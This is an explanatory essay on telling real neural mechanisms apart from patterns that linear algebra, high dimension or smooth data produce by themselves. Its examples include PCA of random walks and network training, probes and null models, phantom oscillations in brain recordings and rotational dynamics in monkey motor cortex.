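# When a proposed neural mechanism is only a redescription of linear algebra

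## Mechanisms, linear algebra and null models

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, is a large collection of simple units whose activity researchers can record as lists of numbers. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers (who study what goes on inside trained AI models) often record this activity while the network does a task, look for a regularity, and offer it as an explanation of how the network does the task. Published regularities include rotations, circles, simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives) and entire learning algorithms. Some have held up well, but others follow from facts of linear algebra or statistics that hold for almost any network, and sometimes for data that no network produced.

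A random walk can produce a pattern that makes neural network training look surprisingly orderly. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly units influence one another. An image classifier such as ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its training traces a path through a space of 25 million dimensions. Li and colleagues (2018) noted that most of the variation along such paths lies in only two directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied the same analysis to a random walk, a path on which every step goes in an unrelated direction. For a long walk in far more dimensions than it has steps, the k-th most important direction carries a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation. The first direction therefore carries 61 percent and the second 15 percent, about three quarters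 in total. When they analysed ResNet-50 in training, the variation fell off across directions much as it does for a random walk with a steady drift.

Li and colleagues' observation was correct but carried little information about training. A *mechanism claim* states that particular parts of a network produce a behaviour by working in a particular way. A *redescription* is a true restatement of a system in other terms that rules out only what the known mathematics already ruled out. Redescriptions can be useful, but they are easy to mistake for mechanisms. We should therefore ask anyone who proposes a mechanism what they are claiming beyond what the mathematics already guarantees.

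### Activation vectors, linear maps and rank

Suppose an input drives a layer's three units to 0.2, 1.5 and 0. The list (0.2, 1.5, 0) is the layer's *activation vector* for that input, and one can picture it as a point in three-dimensional space. A recording from 300 neurons gives a point in 300 dimensions at every moment.

Artificial networks compute each layer from the previous one mostly with *linear maps*, in which each output value is a weighted sum of the inputs. A simple nonlinear step usually follows. For example, the linear map that sends (x, y) to (x + 2y, 2x + 4y) turns both (3, 1) and (5, 0) into (5, 10). The second coordinate of the output is always twice the first, so every output lies on a single line through the origin. A map's *rank* is the number of independent directions its outputs can fill, so this map has rank 1 even though its outputs have two coordinates.

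An experimenter who recorded only those outputs might report that the network had compressed its inputs into a one-dimensional code. That would be true for any inputs, because these weights can produce only one-dimensional outputs. Likewise, if 1,000 units receive all their input through a linear map from a layer of ten units, the signals reaching them span at most ten dimensions, whatever the network has learned.

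### Principal components and the Gram matrix

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the standard tool for examining sets of activation vectors. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction that captures the most variance in the data. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on.

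For example, the four activation vectors A = (2, 2), B = (−2, −2), C = (1, −1) and D = (−1, 1) average to zero, so the data are already centred. The squared distances from the centre add up to 16 along the diagonal through A and B, and to 4 along the other diagonal. The first principal component therefore lies along the diagonal through A and B and accounts for 16/20, or 80 percent, of the variance.

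There is another route to the same answer. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so A and B give 2 × (−2) + 2 × (−2) = −8. The *Gram matrix* is the table of these inner products for all pairs of data points:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The non-zero eigenvalues here are 16 and 4, the two numbers found before. The eigenvector for 16 is proportional to (1, −1, 0, 0). Scaling it to length √16 = 4 gives (2.83, −2.83, 0, 0), the positions of A, B, C and D along the first component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used this equivalence to make their random walk solvable.

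A PCA plot depends only on the inner products between pairs of data points. If entirely different neurons gave the same inner products, the plot would be the same. Someone who knows that similarity fades smoothly with time can predict, before recording anything, that the plot will contain waves. Dyer and Kording, commenting on a study by Shinn, warn that PCA and related methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

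### Probes and interventions

Unlike PCA, a *probe* needs labels. It is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property from activation vectors. Suppose a two-unit layer gives (3, 1) and (4, 2) for friendly film reviews and (1, 3) and (2, 5) for hostile ones. A rule that subtracts the second number from the first and labels positive results friendly classifies all four correctly.

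Such a probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its critique of the field's methods. Researchers test whether the network uses the information with an *intervention*, which means changing the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Suppose a network's output is twice the value of unit a, and a second unit, b, always happens to have the same value as a. A probe does equally well on either unit. When both are 3, the output is 6. Setting a to zero changes the output to 0, but setting only b to zero leaves it at 6.

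Interventions can also mislead. If the output is the larger of a and b, zeroing either unit alone does nothing because the other still supplies the output, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters. Méloux and colleagues point to a real example, the "hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, in which removing seemingly important components of a network left its behaviour intact because other pathways did the same job.

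### Why high dimension misleads

People build their geometric intuition in two and three dimensions, and it is unreliable in 2,000. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the example of peeling an orange. Removing a peel of thickness ε (as a share of the radius) from a d-dimensional ball leaves a fraction (1 − ε)^d of its volume. A 1 percent peel therefore leaves 97 percent of the volume in three dimensions but only about 0.004 percent in 1,000.

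In high dimensions, two random vectors are also usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 equals their inner product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If we pick two such vectors at random in n dimensions and turn the axes so that the first lies along axis one, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. This is 0.71 in the plane, 0.051 for n = 384, the dimension of the text vectors in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), and about 0.022 for n = 2,048, where a typical angle is within a degree or two of 90.

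Two random vectors in n dimensions are rarely far from perpendicular when n is large. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angle between them differs from 90 degrees by ε or more with probability at most K√n(cos ε)^(n−2), where K is a constant. For any fixed ε, this bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. Even the smallest angle in a large random collection approaches 90 degrees, provided the logarithm of the number of vectors stays small compared with n. A simulation in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) drew 100,000 random pairs in 3,072 dimensions, and the smallest angle was 85.29 degrees.

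Unrelated directions in a large network are usually nearly perpendicular, so a near-right angle between two directions is not a discovery. A cosine of 0.2 is nine standard deviations from zero when n = 2,048, even though it looks negligible. Both conclusions assume that directions are spread evenly over the sphere. Real activation vectors often cluster along a few directions, which makes the effective n smaller than the number of units and chance cosines larger.

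Linear readouts hold a different surprise. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 a formula for the number of ways to label p points with two classes such that a flat boundary through the origin separates them:

C(p, n) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p−1 choose i) for i from 0 to n−1]

Orhan (2014) sets out the proof in a page in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. It adds one point at a time and counts how many ways each separable labelling of the old points can be extended. If a boundary that produces the labelling can pass through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways; otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so C(p, n−1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(p+1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n−1), from which the formula follows.

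A probe with an adjustable threshold counts as having one extra dimension, so for four points in a plane, n = 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points form a square, the two inseparable labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. If one corner is lifted out of the plane, n becomes 4 and all 16 labellings are separable. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi note in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) that every labelling of p points is separable when p is no larger than n, and exactly half are when p = 2n. The points must be in *general position*, meaning that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent. This condition is weak, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) lists common kinds of random data that meet it with probability 1. Where it fails,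 fewer labellings are separable.

A probe trained on 2,048-dimensional activations from 1,000 labelled sentences can score 100 percent on those sentences even if the labels are random. Bandeira and colleagues describe the same problem with five photographs of cars and five of bicycles. With enough features, a linear classifier will separate the ten images perfectly but may well fail on an eleventh. Researchers therefore score probes on examples the probe was not trained on. This detects overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the network's own training contributed to the probe's success.

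### Better than which chance?

To answer that, researchers need a *null model*, which is a simpler account, or data generated from it, that keeps the known simple properties of a system but lacks the claimed mechanism. The random walk was a null model that kept the long path and the high dimension but left out the learning. Researchers run the same analysis on the null model and the real system, then compare the results. How they should interpret any difference depends on which properties the null model keeps.

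Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, a language model. On held-out reviews, every layer did much better than random guessing, but none differed reliably from an *untrained baseline*, the same architecture with random weights. The likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word its own random vector, nearly at right angles to the others, so the average over a review keeps a rough record of which words occurred, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the untrained baseline. The sentiment experiment therefore supports the claim that BERT encodes sentiment better than chance, but not that it does so better than a network with random weights.

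The choice of null model matters in a current dispute about similarity between models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared way of representing the world, even when one handles images and another text. Part of the evidence came from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that in its linear form compares the Gram matrices of two models on matched inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that unrelated models do not score zero. With N inputs and layers of d₁ and d₂ units, there are d₁ × d₂ correlations between units. Chance correlations are small, but the score adds up their squares, which cannot cancel. For independent standardised data, the sum averages d₁d₂/(N − 1). Wider models therefore look more alike. Deeper models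 do too, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, and a deeper model has more pairs.

For their null model, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image goes with which caption and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then raised the score's zero point to the level that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. They describe the trend as having largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remains. A score that measures only whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on global geometry.

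You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the shuffling but dispute the conclusion. The surviving score was local and also ignored distances, so either feature could explain why it survived. They therefore built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, it links all inputs into one tree of minimum total length, then counts the links that two models share. This score also survived the shuffling and generally rose with capability. Requiring the distances to match weakened the trend at both local and global scales. On this evidence, models fail to agree on distances more than they fail to agree at large scale.

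### Five outcomes

Once someone has checked a proposed mechanism against the mathematics and against suitable null models, it can end up in one of five places.

| Outcome | What it is | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic identity | A relation that holds for every choice of weights and data, trained or not | A derivation on paper yields it, and random weights satisfy it exactly |
| Generic consequence | A pattern in nearly all data that share a simple property, such as smoothness or high dimension | Synthetic data with that property and nothing else show the same pattern |
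| Inherited structure | A real pattern in a network that comes from the statistics of its training data or from the targets it was given | The pattern is already there in the data or targets, and changes when they change |
| Artifact | A pattern or score that the analysis or the metric produces, and not the system studied | It vanishes under a corrected test or a different metric, or turns up where nothing could have caused it |
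| Specific mechanism | A computation that this network performs and that comparable networks or null models do not | It outlasts the null models, and interventions on the named parts change behaviour as predicted |

A generic consequence can look like an artifact, but the pattern is really present in the system being studied. A random walk, for example, does have most of its variation in two directions. An artifact is produced by the analysis. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The salmon had no such response; the analysis had run many tests without correcting for their number, and some came out positive by chance.

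Parts of a single claim can also fall into different categories. In the dispute over convergence, the part of the CKA trend that comes from width and depth is an artifact. The agreement about neighbours is real, but it may be inherited structure, since training on overlapping pictures and texts could be enough to produce it. Shuffling the captions cannot settle this, because it destroys every link between the two models, including any that came from shared training data.

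## Waves and loops that PCA produces by itself

When researchers apply PCA to data that change gradually over time or space, the components tend to look like waves. The first usually rises or falls once from one end of the data to the other, the second goes down and comes back up, and each later one adds another half-cycle. Plotting two of them against each other gives an arch or a loop. The waves appear whenever the similarity between two observations depends only on how far apart they are, even if nothing in the system oscillates or runs in a circle.

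### Four points on a ring

Suppose a researcher records an animal's brain activity at four evenly spaced places on a circular track. Each activation vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the vectors from the two neighbouring places and 0.2 with the vector from the opposite side. The Gram matrix is then:

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
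| East | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| South | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| West | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row repeats the row above, moved one place to the right, and the number that falls off the end returns at the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix *circulant*. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The full set is:

| Eigenvector | Shape around the ring | Eigenvalue |
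|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | constant | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | one cycle of a cosine | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | one cycle of a sine | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | two cycles | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

PCA first subtracts the average activation vector, which removes the constant pattern and its eigenvalue of 2.2. The remaining eigenvalues sum to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8, and the cosine and sine patterns account for 1.6 of this, or 89 percent. Scaling these two patterns to length √0.8 puts north at (0.63, 0), east at (0, 0.63), south at (−0.63, 0) and west at (0, −0.63), all on a circle of radius 0.63.

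Other similarity values change each wave's share of the variance but not the waves themselves. With similarities of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, the cosine and sine still put the four places on a circle and carry 78 percent of the variance. Smoothness affects only the order of the components. If opposite places were more alike than neighbours, with similarities of, say, 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) would become the first component, with an eigenvalue of 1.1 against 0.5 each for the cosine and sine.

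The argument works for any number of points. Write s(m) for the similarity of two points m places apart on a ring of n, and take a cosine wave with k cycles, whose value at point j is cos(2πkj/n). Row i of the Gram matrix turns this wave into

Σ s(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/n), summed over all m.

The addition formula for cosines splits each term into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine parts cancel, because a point m places ahead is exactly as similar as a point m places behind. This leaves

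cos(2πki/n) × Σ s(m) cos(2πkm/n),

which is the original wave multiplied by a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector whatever the similarities are, and the constant is its eigenvalue. Sine waves work the same way. These sines and cosines are the *Fourier modes* of the ring, waves of a single frequency that serve as building blocks for other functions, and the eigenvalues are the discrete Fourier transform of the similarities.

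Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derived a corresponding result for physical systems on a grid of any dimension in which all sites are equivalent. Photographs behave in much the same way, since nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness wherever they are in the picture. Dyer and Kording cite as the precedent a 1992 paper by Hancock, Baddeley and Smith, in which PCA of natural images produced Fourier components. Likewise, if PCA arranges a language model's representations of the months in a circle, the circle alone is evidence only that the similarity between months falls with their separation in the same way all around the year.

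### From a ring to a line

Most recordings have a beginning and an end, so the last moment doesn't wrap around to the first. If similarity still depends only on the gap between two moments, the Gram matrix is *Toeplitz*, meaning that it has the same number all along each diagonal. Its eigenvectors are only approximately waves, because moments near the ends have neighbours on only one side. The approximation improves as the recording gets longer compared with the time over which similarity fades.

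The random walk is a convenient case, since random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another. Take a very short walk of three perpendicular steps, each of length 1, that visits (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The squared distance between any two positions is simply the number of steps between them. PCA gives these coordinates:

| Position | First component (68%) | Second component (20%) | Third component (12%) |
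|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The first column follows half a cycle of a cosine, the second follows a full cycle, and the third follows one and a half cycles. On a plot of the second component against the first, the four positions form a U, although the walk never turned back towards its start.

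Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that long walks do the same. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular, the Gram matrix depends on how many steps separate two positions and hardly at all on their directions. In a long walk it approaches a circulant matrix, and the k-th component follows cos(πkt/n) at step t of n. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give *Lissajous curves*, the loops that a point traces when it oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the predicted and observed waves mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted lines.

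The steps can come from almost any distribution, as long as they average to zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The walk may not need that many dimensions, since a commenter on the blog post *the purposeful drunkard* reports that the first component tends to keep at least 61 percent of the variance even when steps far outnumber dimensions.

### Paths of networks in training

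Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these curves with the training of two models, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ResNet-50-v2 on the much larger ImageNet. In the middle of training, ResNet's component plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk. A random walk produces a parabola without heading towards any solution, so the parabola alone doesn't show that the network turned away from one solution and towards another.

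ResNet's steady drift added variance along the first component, which made the ends of the parabola flare outwards in the plots. In a long walk, drift does not change the other components.

In the linear classifier, however, the variance had spread more evenly over the components after the first by the middle of training. The same happens in a random walk when each step also includes a pull back towards a minimum. In a very high-dimensional space, such a walk settles at a fixed distance from the minimum and wanders over a sphere, whereas in two or three dimensions it keeps returning to the minimum. If the pull removes 1 percent of the distance at each step, the sphere's radius is about seven step lengths. So the shares of variance gave some information about training, although the loops did not.

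### Horseshoes in voting records

Statisticians knew a version of this effect decades earlier from *multidimensional scaling*, a method that takes a table of distances between items and looks for points in a few dimensions whose distances match the table. The classical form squares the distances, subtracts row and column averages, and multiplies by −½. The result is a Gram matrix, and the remaining steps are the same as in PCA.

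In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives, keeping the 401 members who took part in at least 90 percent of them. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. They trusted small distances more than large ones, so they replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which barely changes a distance of 0.1 but shrinks a distance of 1 to 0.63. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

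Diaconis and colleagues explained the horseshoe by imagining members evenly spaced along a line from left to right. Each bill has a cut-point on the line, and members on opposite sides of it vote differently. If cut-points are equally likely everywhere, the chance that two members disagree equals the distance between them. Classical scaling would recover the straight line from these exact distances. When the distances are compressed, the table is still Toeplitz, but its leading eigenvectors are waves and the line bends into a horseshoe.

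The bend therefore requires no second political dimension that separates moderates from both extremes. The order along the curve is still meaningful, because in the model it matches the members' order from left to right. In the real data, the most extreme members sit slightly inside the tips, so the order near the ends should be interpreted with care. Ecologists found a similar horseshoe in a 1991 survey of environmental conditions in Belgium, where position along the curve closely followed altitude.

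### Waves on genetic maps

Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, credit Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues with the first use of PCA on genetic data. That group mapped human genetic variation by shading each place according to its value on a component. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of particular migrations, including the spread of farming from the Near East into Europe.

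John Novembre and Matthew Stephens challenged this in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008). They simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, at the same rate everywhere, and applied PCA. The simulations included no great migration, but the component maps showed gradients and waves much like the published ones. Under short-range mixing, genetic similarity fades with distance, which geneticists call *isolation by distance*. The covariances then form something close to a two-dimensional Toeplitz matrix. On a roughly square territory, the slowest waves are two gradients at right angles to each other, followed by more complicated patterns. Felsenstein's *Covariation of gene frequencies in a stepping-stone lattice of populations* (2014) later obtained the eigenvectors of the migration matrix for such a grid without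 the special assumptions about its edges that earlier work had needed.

Farmers may still have spread into Europe as Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues believed, but the waves are poor evidence for it because ordinary mixing between neighbours would have produced similar ones.

The components still carry information about history. McVean (2009) showed in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* that a sample's position follows from the average time back to a common ancestor for each pair of genomes. But two histories with the same average times would give the same plot.

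In *The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population* (2011), latitude alone accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the first principal component, and adding longitude explained less than one percentage point more. Sweden is long from north to south and fairly narrow, so isolation by distance would make a north-south gradient the default first component. A Swede's value on that component is still a useful clue to where they come from.

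A researcher looking for a particular migration can first try to remove the patterns that PCA produces by default. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined PCA with a statistical model of how similarity declines with distance, to correct the components for that decline.

### Phantom oscillations in brain recordings

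Brain recordings are smooth in time, and often in space. Max Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that such data can have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. He identified two causes, smoothness and shifts. In a shift, the same signal arrives earlier in some recordings than in others, or appears at a slightly different place.

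PCA can produce waves from shifted copies of a signal even when the signal is jagged. In an online demonstration, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random numbers, repeated each five times to make a list of 250, and generated 1,000 copies, each rotated by a random amount. The principal components were sine and cosine waves. The average product of the entries at positions i and j, taken over all possible rotations, depends only on the gap between i and j, so the covariance matrix is circulant whatever numbers are in the list.

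Small shifts are enough. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped burst z(t), each scaled by its own factor aᵢ. If the bursts line up perfectly, one component describes everything. But researchers often pool neurons from different sessions, and the timing of an animal's responses varies between sessions. If neuron i is off by a small time τᵢ, its activity is approximately

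aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

The second term in the expansion adds a component shaped like z′, the rate of change of the burst, which goes up and then down. The next term adds one shaped like the second derivative, which has three humps. If the burst has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the shifts have one of 50 milliseconds, the second component accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance. According to the appendix, this is probably why two components in a memory experiment closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading component.

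The code for Shinn's article, *figures from pca paper* (Shinn, 2024), simulates 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, and uses functional MRI scans and electrical recordings from monkeys. The recordings include Roitman and Shadlen's 2002 data from monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving.

Shinn also found that ordinary cross-validation, in which a researcher fits components to one part of the data and tests them on the rest, does not detect phantom oscillations. The held-out recordings are as smooth as the others, so the same waves describe them equally well. Shinn therefore proposed other procedures for detecting phantom oscillations.

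A wave that PCA produces by itself can still be a useful coordinate. If the amount of the second wave in an animal's recordings reliably differs between correct and incorrect choices, that difference is real, even though PCA produces the wave's shape by default.

### Comparing a wave with smooth noise

According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which summarises Shinn's work, phantom oscillations can be recognised because they appear at several frequencies at once, one per component, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. A real rhythm should produce more variance at its own frequency than equally smooth noise would.

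Climate scientists built a test on this idea long before Shinn's article. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith used singular spectrum analysis, which in effect applies PCA to a single series and delayed copies of itself. The method returns waves from nearly any series, so they tested for oscillations against coloured noise, which consists of random series whose successive values are correlated. They counted a wave as a discovery only if it carried more variance than it usually would in such noise.

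Neuroscientists often shift their own data instead. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* (2026) tests whether activity in the mouse cortex reveals how far a trial has progressed. The researchers shifted each trial's activity in time by a random amount, the same for every neuron, and wrapped the end around to the beginning. This keeps the smoothness of the activity and the relations between neurons but breaks the link to the stage of the trial. They repeated the whole analysis on 500 shifted versions for each mouse. A decoder that relied only on slow change should do about as well on the shifted data as on the real data.

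Some loops have stronger evidence. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* (2023) reports that mouse brain activity moved around a ring in the first two principal components, and it uses the angle around the ring to track each sequence. It compares the pattern with two kinds of shuffled data. It also reports slow oscillations in individual cells, which PCA cannot have produced because the cells were recorded without it.

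*From Neurons to Neutrons* defends a pattern that PCA found in an artificial network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. In the vectors the network had learned for each number of protons, the first two components separated even numbers from odd ones, among other regularities. Smoothness does not explain this split, because alternation between neighbours is the fastest possible wave, like (1, −1, 1, −1) on the ring, and PCA on smooth data ranks that wave last. The split probably comes from physics, since nuclei with even numbers of protons tend to be more tightly bound, which would make it an inherited structure.

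The other waves and loops in smooth data belong mostly under generic consequence. The waves on genetic maps accurately reflect that neighbouring populations are more alike than distant ones, although Novembre and Stephens call them mathematical artifacts. A claim that a brain area oscillates is an artifact if its only evidence is a wave-shaped component of recordings that do not themselves oscillate. ResNet's drift went beyond the plain random walk, but any training process that kept moving in the same direction would show this, so it does not qualify as a specific mechanism.

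## Rotating activity in motor cortex

When a monkey reaches, neurons in its motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, fire in complicated patterns. A single neuron may become active, fall silent and become active again within half a second. Researchers had long tried to explain these patterns by what each neuron represents, such as the direction or speed of the hand. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) instead proposed treating motor cortex as a *dynamical system*, one whose current state largely determines what it does next. Their main evidence was that the neurons' combined activity rotates during a reach, even though reaching is not rhythmic. The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* calls the article foundational and reports almost 1,500 citations.

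Churchland and colleagues wrote the general idea as

dr/dt = f(r) + u(t),

where r is the activity vector, f is a rule internal to the system and u is input from elsewhere. If f and u can be anything, this equation fits every possible recording, because one can set f to zero and let u equal whatever change occurred. The proposal has content only as far as it restricts f or u. Rotation is a restriction on f. Much of the later dispute is about u.

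### How jPCA looks for a rotation

PCA ranks directions by variance and has no way of favouring a rotation, so Churchland and colleagues designed a method called *jPCA*. They first average each neuron's firing over many repetitions of the same reach, which they call a condition. At every moment they subtract the neuron's average over all conditions, leaving only what differs between reaches. PCA then reduces the population to its six leading components. Finally, they compare the six-dimensional state x at each moment with its rate of change, and fit

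dx/dt = Mx.

They fit this equation twice, once allowing M to be any six-by-six matrix and once requiring it to be *skew-symmetric*, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry.

Two dimensions are enough to see what this restriction does. An entry on the diagonal stays in place when rows and columns swap, so it must equal its own negative, which makes it zero. The other two entries must be opposites. The matrix therefore has rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), and a state (x, y) changes according to

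dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx.

With ω = 2, a state at (3, 0) has velocity (0, 6), and a state at (0, 3) has velocity (−6, 0). Both velocities are at right angles to the line from the centre to the state. This holds everywhere, because the inner product of position and velocity is x(−ωy) + y(ωx) = 0. The state therefore stays at the same distance from the centre and circles it at a constant ω radians per second. No choice of ω can make the state grow, decay or travel in a straight line.

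An unrestricted matrix can do all of these. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −5) and (3, −1) is the sum of a skew-symmetric matrix and a symmetric one. The skew-symmetric matrix, with rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), rotates the state, and the symmetric matrix, with both rows equal to (−1, −1), squeezes it along one diagonal. In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has 15 free numbers, compared with 36 for an unrestricted matrix, and describes up to three rotations in planes at right angles to one another. The jPCA plots show the plane of the fastest rotation.

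There is always a best-fitting skew-symmetric matrix, even if it fits badly, so jPCA returns a plane for any data. It also orients the plane so that the average rotation is anticlockwise. Evidence of rotation has to come from how well the skew-symmetric matrix fits compared with an unrestricted one, and from whether the state moves at right angles to its position.

### The original recordings

Churchland and colleagues analysed nine data sets from four monkeys, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach. Seven came from single electrodes and contained 469 neurons in total. The other two came from implanted arrays, which recorded 364 single neurons or small clusters simultaneously. Two monkeys made only straight reaches, and the other two also made curved reaches around barriers.

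In each data set, the population state rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions. Its starting position depended on activity while the monkey was preparing to move. The skew-symmetric matrix fitted almost as well as the unrestricted one, and the angle between position and velocity was usually close to 90 degrees. On average, the main plane captured 28 percent of the variance, close to the 29 percent captured by the second and third principal components together, so the rotation was not a weak pattern that jPCA had extracted from noise. Two or three planes, with rotations at different speeds, captured 50 to 70 percent.

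The plots cover only 200 milliseconds. In separate fits for slow and fast reaches in two monkeys, the main rotation ran at 8.8 to 13.5 radians per second, or about 100 to 155 degrees in that time. Over a longer period, the activity completed one to one and a half cycles.

Several controls made the result harder to dismiss. Churchland and colleagues shuffled the data in several ways, and jPCA found no rotational structure in the shuffled versions. They also simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, and others tuned to a mixture of its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Neither population's activity rotated consistently, and neither did the monkeys' recorded muscle activity, although it also rose and fell several times.

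One model of how a rotation could produce a reach treats the activity of a shoulder muscle as the sum of two brief oscillations, one fast and one slow. Their sizes and starting phases vary from reach to reach, but their frequencies stay fixed. The sums correlated with the recorded muscle activity at 0.97 to 0.99, but a close fit was to be expected with so many adjustable sizes and phases. A better test was the model's prediction that faster reaches need larger rotations, not faster ones. The neural data matched this prediction, and the fitted rotations were slightly slower for fast reaches.

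Churchland and colleagues did not claim to know which circuit produces the rotation. The circuit could lie within motor cortex or run through the spinal cord and other parts of the brain. They ruled out feedback from the moving arm as the source of roughly the first 150 milliseconds of rotation, because the hand had not yet moved. The university announced the work more boldly, under the headline *Neural Rhythms Drive Reaching Movements* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2012).

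### Neurons that fire in sequence

Suppose that every neuron in a population oscillates at the same frequency and neuron n lags behind by a phase φₙ. Its activity is

cos(ωt − φₙ) = cos φₙ cos ωt + sin φₙ sin ωt.

The numbers cos φₙ form one fixed pattern across the population and the numbers sin φₙ form another. Over time, the first pattern rises and falls as a cosine and the second as a sine, so the population's state travels around an ellipse. The ellipse is a circle if the lags φₙ are spread evenly over a cycle, and it collapses to a line if all the neurons peak together. For activity at a single frequency, "the population rotates" and "the neurons peak one after another" describe the same thing.

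Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* that this is essentially what Churchland and colleagues had found. Using the published data from one monkey, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, they sorted the neurons by when each reached its peak on average. The neurons peaked one after another, in roughly the same order from reach to reach. When they averaged the early, middle and late neurons separately and plotted the three averages against one another, they got curved paths much like those from jPCA.

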